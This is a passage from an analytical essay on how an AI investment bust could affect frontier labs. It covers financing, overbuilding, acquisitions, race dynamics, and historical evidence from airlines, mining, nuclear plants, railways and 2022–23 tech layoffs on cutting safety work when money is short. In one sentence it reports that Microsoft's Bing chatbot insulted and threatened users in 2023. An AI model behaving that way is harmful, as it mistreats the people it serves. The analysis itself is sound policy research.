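| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average | 52% | 51% |

The averages are very close, but the table leaves out every company that failed after 2000. The crash was also only beginning that year. The Nasdaq Composite eventually fell by 78% and did not return to its old peak until 2015, so Newman does not think a fall of 18% is a burst bubble. Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard is less reassured, and told clients that strong demand and profits do not mean the danger has passed, because investors were just as optimistic early in 2000.

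Huxiu's article distinguishes falls in share prices by whether they damage the businesses themselves, which is a better test than the size of the fall. Technology shares dropped by 13% to 26% four times between 1996 and early 2000 and recovered each time. The fifth fall damaged businesses because companies could no longer raise money and so cancelled orders, which reduced their suppliers' profits and pushed shares down again.

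AI showed little sign of this by early December 2026. Anthropic completed the largest listing in history that fall, and Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. Several influences on share prices had little to do with AI's prospects. The US central bank was raising interest rates, ten-year government bonds paid nearly 5%, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November. Nvidia's shares rose sharply on November 23, when the board reinstated him.

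Interest rates contributed to this fall, so it is only a partial test of whether investors drive labs. Anthropic delayed its next model soon afterwards, but it had just raised $81.3 billion, so the delay does not show how a lab behaves when it cannot raise money.

### Whether companies have overbuilt

Railway and telecom companies built ahead of paying customers. AI companies so far have not, according to Warren and Gildea. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue must grow by 64% a year to cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years.

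If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143. If revenue grows by 64% a year for two years, it will reach about 385, so that must be roughly what the larger set of data centres will cost each year. The table shows what happens if revenue grows more slowly.

| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years | Share of the cost it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 385 | 100% |
| 50% | 322 | 84% |
| 30% | 242 | 63% |
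| None | 143 | 37% |

Even growth of 30% a year would leave more than a third of the cost uncovered. Anthropic has grown much faster than 64% a year, but the whole industry has to grow at that rate. Some of the revenue also comes from labs that pay for compute with investors' money, and that part would shrink if investors lost interest. British railway companies had money for years after their shares peaked because shareholders had already promised it, but AI labs have no such claim on their investors.

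Companies may not build everything they have announced. They can still cancel orders for chips that suppliers haven't delivered, and 24/7 Wall St. expects only 84 of the 157 gigawatts of planned data centres to exist by 2030. That would leave almost half the planned capacity unbuilt, compared with about a third of the railways that Parliament authorised.

The AI boom is comparable in scale to the largest earlier booms. Croucher cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion by 2030. More than a decade ago, Odlyzko estimated that British railway building in the 1840s was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion in an economy the size of the United States. The US economy has roughly doubled since then, so the same share would be $8 trillion to $10 trillion today. By this measure, the AI boom is smaller than the British railway boom, although Tiarsmith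 reports that a Brookings paper projects AI will take a larger share of the economy than the American railway boom did.

### Who would take over a failing lab

The most likely buyers are companies that already have chips, cash and customers, especially Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. Some already own shares in the labs. As large suppliers, they would be among a lab's creditors and could accept ownership instead of repayment.

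Buyers might not acquire the whole company. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license the models of the lab Inflection, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its leaders. Roytburg (2025), in *An AI super-bull who just backed the Nvidia-Groq deal*, describes the agreement as Nvidia's largest ever. Deals like these give the buyer the people and technology it most wants and leave long leases and lawsuits with the original company.

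Competition law could prevent some purchases. If Google bought Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the three strongest developers would become one. US authorities can accept such a merger if the weaker company would otherwise fail and has looked for a buyer that would harm competition less. They would probably be stricter about foreign buyers. Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong withdrew from a planned joint purchase of Global Crossing with ST Telemedia in 2003 because of a US national security review. A frontier model would raise greater security concerns than Global Crossing's undersea cables.

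A failing lab's models are files that cost almost nothing to copy. A court could let several companies license them, and a careless sale or a disgruntled employee could release copies that no one can control. A buyer would not have to keep the lab's safety framework, because it is a company policy and not a legal duty attached to the model.

Labs rent most of their chips, so the owners or their lenders would keep them and look for new renters. Suppose renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, of which $2.00 repays its purchase price and 50 cents pays for power and upkeep. If a new owner buys the chip for a quarter of its original price, it needs to charge only $1.00 an hour to cover both. At that price, every surviving lab could rent two and a half times as much compute for the same money.

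### Whether a bust would slow the race

A race with fewer labs should be safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and his co-authors, the chance of disaster was 80% with five teams but 50% with two. A bust could also make investors doubt that coming first is worth so much, which would reduce the reward for hurrying.

But the companies that survive a bust might compete harder. After absorbing many smaller companies, Britain's large railway companies continued to build lines to keep one another out of their territory. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) shows that a second boom added about as much track as the first. Opaque accounting and new kinds of finance helped to attract the money, less than 20 years after investors had lost heavily in the first boom. A bust in AI might also bring only a pause in building.

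Cheap compute counteracts a slowdown at first. Suppose two labs each use 100 units of compute, and each lab's supply would double every year if the boom continued. Now suppose instead that one lab fails, the other rents all 200 units, and total capacity then grows by only 20% a year.

| | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab if the boom continues | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
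| The surviving lab after a bust | 200 | 240 | 288 | 346 |

For a little over a year, the surviving lab has more compute than it would have had if the boom had continued, and after that it has much less. A bust would probably delay self-improving AI if it is several years away, but if a lab is within a year of building it, cheap chips could bring it closer, when fewer competitors and outside investors would be watching.

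The survivor must also be able to pay for the extra chips. Google could use income from its other businesses, while a lab that depends on new investment might have to cut back even at lower prices. A bust would therefore favour developers that need outside investors least. New companies could also benefit from cheap chips, as internet companies did from cheap fibre. If enough of them trained powerful models, the number of competitors would rise again.

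## What happened to safety when companies ran short of money

A bust could change how the surviving labs behave. A lab that cannot raise money has to spend less, and safety work is easy to cut if it brings in no sales. No frontier lab has yet been through this, so the best evidence comes from industries such as airlines, manufacturing and mining, where governments have counted accidents for decades.

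### Profits, debts and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accidents of 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their profits in the previous year. Rose used a Poisson model, a standard way to estimate how often rare events happen:

Expected accidents = D × e^(βm + other factors)

D is the number of flights and m is the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. The other factors include flight length and the airline's experience. Rose estimated β at about −0.97, so an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher would have about 7% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

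Lasting differences in management, which might affect both profits and accidents, cannot explain the link between them, because it became stronger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. At small airlines, the same rise in margin went with about 14% to 19% fewer accidents. At the largest airlines, Rose found no clear effect, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because inspectors watched them more closely.

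Earlier research, including a 1986 study by the economist Devra Golbe, had found little connection between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose points out that those studies were small, and accidents are so rare that a small study can easily miss an effect of this size.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found a similar pattern in workplace injuries. They matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 US workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. At the average injury rate, that is about one extra injury a year for every 430 workers. A rise in injuries did not predict a later rise in debt, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

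Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. The last column of the table shows the effect of a typical variation in cash flow.

| Event | Companies affected | Effect on injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer |
| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Those with large debts falling due lost cash | 11.9% more |
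| Changes in oil prices from 2002 to 2009 | Oil companies had more cash for their other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% fewer |

Each test has weaknesses. Injuries at companies with large debts falling due were already following a different trend before the credit crisis, and the oil test covered only 19 oil companies. But the results of all three tests are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if separate flaws had produced them.

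Some evidence points the other way. In 2003 Golbe and Randall Filer found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. An AI lab could similarly keep every promise in its safety framework while cutting research the framework does not mention.

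Customers can also be at risk when a company is short of money. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of failing, were more likely to recall products, and that their recalls were more serious. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls, which is some evidence that the shortage of money was the cause.

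Loan agreements often set financial limits, and when a company breaches them, its lenders gain more say over how it runs the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after such breaches, and attributed this to pressure from creditors to cut costs. Earlier research had mostly found that supervision by lenders helped companies, so such supervision may protect the lenders' money while leaving workers less safe. If an AI lab fell behind on its bills, cloud companies and bondholders might also press it to cut costs.

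### Pressure in good years

Companies also cut safety spending when they have plenty of money. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that US investigators partly blamed pressure to cut costs, although BP had made more than $15 billion in profit the year before. The refinery's managers still had a budget to meet.

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied the pressure to meet profit forecasts. Analysts at banks and research firms predict a listed company's earnings per share, and its share price often falls if it misses the forecast. A company about to miss by a cent can still meet the forecast by postponing maintenance or making people work harder.

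UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a study by Caskey and Ozel that used injury records for 868 companies from 2002 to 2011. Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher at companies that met their earnings forecast exactly, or beat it by no more than two cents, than at companies that missed it or beat it by more. The companies that narrowly succeeded also got more output from each worker and cut discretionary spending.

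Companies that missed their forecasts badly did not have this problem, perhaps because small savings would not have been enough to meet the forecast. The same may be true of airlines. According to BYU, a study by its professor Peter Madsen of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. This is hard to reconcile with Rose's finding that higher profits went with fewer accidents. But the two studies cover different periods and measure profit differently, so a shortage of money and a narrow miss could both be dangerous.

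Caskey and Ozel found that outside pressure could protect workers. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong. They were 4.8% lower in states where injury insurance was expensive, since an accident there would raise a company's costs more. Companies that relied on government contracts, which often go to bidders with good safety records, also had fewer injuries.

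Analysts' forecasts can encourage companies to neglect safety, but their attention also seems able to discourage it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety when more analysts were listening. But analysts can ask about injuries because companies have to record them, and no lab has to publish a comparable count of alignment failures.

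Mining provides the best evidence for separating the effects of a shortage of money from those of pressure to produce. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how US metal mines responded to changes in world prices. A higher price gives a mine more cash to spend on safety, but it also means an hour spent on repairs or training costs more in lost sales. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose when prices rose, so the pressure to produce had the stronger effect. When mines gained cash without this added pressure, injuries fell.

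Like a mine when prices are high, a frontier lab in a boom can afford more safety work, but a month's delay also costs it more.

### When new owners want profits

From the late 1990s, US utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices, rather than at prices regulators set to cover costs. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the transfers.

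An earlier version of the study, in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), estimated that unplanned changes in power output, a sign of malfunctions, fell by 17%, fires by 46% and serious enforcement actions by 35%. These estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman could rule out even a moderate increase. The reactors also produced more electricity. Reactors earn a large profit for each hour they run, so the new owners lost a lot of money whenever a safety problem shut one down.

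This is some of the best evidence for the charter value argument, which holds that a company is careful when it has a profitable business to lose. But Hausman warns that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and might not hold for a plant that is about to close anyway. The study also cannot show whether a meltdown became less likely, because nobody can measure that risk directly. AI labs have no regulator with comparable powers, and an unsafe model can keep earning money.

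Market pressure can give airlines only a weak incentive to prevent crashes. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that passenger demand for an airline fell little after a crash. The airline's shareholders lost money, but far less than the crash cost society.

Private equity firms also have a reputation for cutting costs. They buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and sell them a few years later. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied purchases of 244 listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. Over the four years after a purchase, injury rates fell by 11% to 15% compared with similar workplaces at other companies. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just hiding injuries.

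Injuries fell less when the buyer had borrowed more, which fits the earlier evidence on debt. They fell more at companies that many analysts had followed and whose large shareholders had traded often. One explanation is that managers could plan further ahead once they no longer had to satisfy stock market investors every quarter. Cohn and colleagues consider this explanation speculative, but if it is right, Anthropic's listing exposed the company to a pressure that these buyouts removed.

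### A safety law in a financial panic

On 2 March 1893 President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, one of the first US laws to protect workers from dangerous equipment. To join two freight cars, a railway worker usually stood between them as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin. Many lost fingers or hands, and some were crushed to death. Workers also had to climb along the roofs of moving trains to turn the brakes by hand.

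The act required couplers that locked when cars met and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required enough air brakes for the driver to control a train from the engine. Railways had until 1 January 1898 to comply, and the fine was $100 for each violation.

Two months after Harrison signed the act, share prices collapsed and a severe depression began. By June 1894, 192 railways with about 40,000 miles of line were being run by receivers, whom courts appoint to manage insolvent companies. Congress left the act in force, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, extended the deadline to 1 January 1900 and then to 1 August 1900.

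The commission's yearly statistics, which run to the end of June, show how many employees died or suffered injuries while coupling cars.

| Year | Railway employees | Deaths | Injuries | Deaths per 100,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 874,000 | 433 | 11,277 | 50 |
| 1894 | 780,000 | 251 | 7,240 | 32 |
| 1897 | 823,000 | 214 | 6,283 | 26 |
| 1900 | 1,018,000 | 282 | 5,229 | 28 |
| 1902 | 1,189,000 | 167 | 2,864 | 14 |

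The death rate fell by about a third between 1893 and 1894, before most railways had changed their equipment. Traffic had dropped, so crews coupled fewer cars. Companies had also laid off many workers and probably kept the more experienced ones. The depression therefore made railway work safer at first, but it also bankrupted companies that needed to buy safer equipment.

The new couplers account for more of the later improvement. About a quarter of cars had them in 1893, half in mid-1897 and more than nine in ten by mid-1900. The death rate barely changed between 1897 and 1900, as traffic recovered and crews had to join old couplers to new ones. It then halved in the next two years. At the 1897 rate, about 310 workers would have died in 1902 instead of 167.

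Railways had begun to adopt the equipment before the law required it. Their trade association chose a standard automatic coupler in 1887, when passenger trains already had air brakes and safer couplers. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, writes that the industry faced little formal regulation in the heyday of passenger trains but regulated itself substantially. Companies protected passengers, who could choose another railway, sooner than freight crews.

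A railway also gained little by fitting new couplers to only its own freight cars, since they travelled all over the country and were joined to other companies' cars, which had old ones. The act solved this by giving every railway the same deadline. It also let a railway that had fitted air brakes refuse cars without them.

Without the law, railways would probably have bought the new couplers mainly when they replaced old cars, and a company in receivership buys few new cars. If they had replaced 5% of their cars each year, it would have taken 14 years for the share of cars with the new couplers to rise from 25% to 95%. Under the law it took about seven, despite the depression and the extensions. Railways that were short of money could still delay, but the law kept them from delaying indefinitely.

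Later research suggests that safety laws matter most when companies have little reason to be careful without them. *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* found that safety rules were most closely linked to better safety in the years when price controls had weakened railways' own incentives to operate safely.

In the act, Congress could require a device that the industry had already tested. AI laws lack this advantage because nobody has yet found a reliable way to make a very capable model safe.

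### Safety teams at technology companies

The closest precedent for AI labs is the job cuts at large technology companies in 2022 and 2023. Interest rates were rising, growth had slowed after the pandemic, and investors wanted lower costs. The companies cut hundreds of thousands of jobs, including some in teams that removed harmful posts or studied the ethics of AI.

| Company | Cuts to safety and ethics work | Finances at the time |
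|---|---|---|
| Twitter, later X | About 30% of content-safety staff worldwide, and all but one of its AI ethics team | $13 billion of new debt from Elon Musk's purchase |
| Meta | A "responsible innovation" team of about two dozen people, and more than 100 jobs related to trust and integrity | $23 billion profit in 2022 |
| Microsoft | An AI ethics team that shrank from 30 people in 2020 to about seven in October 2022 and none in March 2023 | $73 billion profit in the year to June 2022 |
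| Google | At least a third of Jigsaw, a unit that works against extremism and misinformation | $60 billion profit in 2022 at its parent company |

Of these four companies, only Twitter was short of money. The others could easily have paid for these teams, so they must have decided that other things mattered more. Microsoft's priority was probably speed. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording in which an executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. In January 2023, Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts and a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, within a week of each other.

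Some safety work survived the cuts. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules, and Meta said it still had about 40,000 people working on safety and security. The AI ethics teams were tiny compared with their companies, so closing them saved little money. The teams may have been vulnerable because their job was to question products that other teams wanted to launch.

There is more evidence about the effects at Twitter than elsewhere, because Australia's online safety regulator made the company answer questions. In January 2024 the regulator reported that the number of engineers working on safety had fallen from 279 to 55. The company had become 20% slower to respond to reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for hateful private messages.

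Daniel Hickey and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech on Twitter was about 50% higher in the months after Musk bought it than in the months before. The staff cuts may have contributed, but Musk also changed the site's rules and restored banned accounts, so the study cannot separate their effects.

The effect of losing Microsoft's ethics team is even harder to judge. In February 2023 the company's new Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, and Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. A larger ethics team might have caught the problem, but more ordinary testing might have too.

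The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks, but it did not begin to apply to them until August 2023, after most of these cuts. The companies had few legal duties to consider when they chose which jobs to keep.

### Which AI safety work is most exposed

The work most likely to survive a downturn is work that a lab would lose money by stopping.

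| Main protection | Examples | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Tests for dangerous abilities, reports of serious incidents, a published safety framework | Small fines, vague standards or postponed deadlines |
| Customer contracts | Security, privacy and reliability | Customers who accept less in return for a lower price |
| Use in the product | Training models to follow instructions and answer truthfully | Very little while the lab still sells the model |
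| Goodwill alone | Checking for hidden aims, searching for unknown dangers, long-term alignment research, grants to outsiders | A shortage of cash, new leaders or the departure of staff who care |

Labs have more than one reason to keep funding some safety work. A lab may monitor its customers partly to obey the law and partly to avoid a scandal that would hurt its business. The same is true of security, since a stolen model could help a competitor as well as a criminal.

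Laws still give safety work little protection. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at its current pace, which is more than the company seems to spend on safety compute in a year. California requires large labs to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. A lab can also rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, so the law does more to ensure that a framework exists than to keep its safeguards in place.

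Cuts to the least protected work may not show up in a lab's total safety spending. In the earlier example, a lab spent $2 billion on safety, including $400 million on alignment research. If it cut the total by 15% and protected everything that customers or regulators would notice, alignment research would fall to $100 million, a 75% cut.

When money runs short, staff are more exposed to cuts than compute, because a lab with take-or-pay contracts must pay for compute whether or not it uses it. If a small team leaves, its knowledge may also be harder to replace than the chips. Debt overhang would give a heavily indebted lab another reason to cut long-term research, since much of the return would go to its creditors.

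A listed lab could make smaller cuts without being short of money. Anthropic's safety work may use about $300 million of compute a quarter. Halving that would free $150 million, or about 8% of the company's adjusted third-quarter profit, which could be enough to meet a profit target it would otherwise narrowly miss. Investors would see the higher profit but not the safety tests the company had skipped. Such cuts are less likely at Anthropic because its founders hold a majority of the votes, but they are still possible.

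The studies of older industries suggest some remedies. Unions, insurance premiums and government contracts seem to have protected workers by making neglect expensive or giving someone the power to object. A government could, for example, make a good safety record a condition of its AI contracts. Insurers are less likely to help soon, since Anthropic has warned that they may lack the expertise to judge AI risks.

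### Whether a slower pace would make up for the cuts

A shortage of money could make AI safer by slowing development, even if it also led labs to cut safety work. Suppose a lab releases four powerful models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. If a shortage of money reduces that to two releases a year, the yearly risk falls unless cuts to safety work raise each model's risk to about 2% or more.

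But the lab may have to build the same number of models to reach a given level of capability, however long that takes. If it needs eight, and cuts raise the risk from each model from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk rises from 7.7% over two years to 11.4% over four. The slowdown would then delay the danger but also increase it, unless someone used the extra two years to make the models safer.

That work could come from governments, universities or independent testers, which do not all depend on the labs for money. A bust would give governments more time to write rules and researchers more time to study each model before the next one replaced it. But it would also shrink the fortunes that pay for much independent safety research, and politicians may give AI less attention when its companies are in trouble.

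In Gan's model of three racing labs, a slower pace reduced the risk far more than a larger safety budget did. The mining study found that pressure to produce mattered more than a shortage of cash. Both results favour a slowdown, but Gan's figures depend on assumptions about future AI. The mining result may not apply to AI labs, because a lab that slows down may still have the same dangerous work to do later, while a mine that produces less does not.

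A bust is a poor substitute for an agreement to slow down. In a planned slowdown, labs keep their safety staff and use the time for testing. In a bust, each lab may expect to fail unless its next model succeeds, and Hausman warned that a nuclear plant's owner in that position might skip repairs.

The fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 did not show whether AI labs cut safety work when they run short of money, because the leading labs still had money. By early December there was no public sign that any of them had cut safety work to save cash, and Anthropic had moved more staff to it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers three days after the fall began, but there is no evidence that it did so to cut costs.

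The fall could still affect the labs later if it makes borrowing more expensive for the companies that rent them computing capacity. OpenAI may come under greater financial pressure sooner, because it has postponed its stock market listing and could need to raise money while investors are still nervous.
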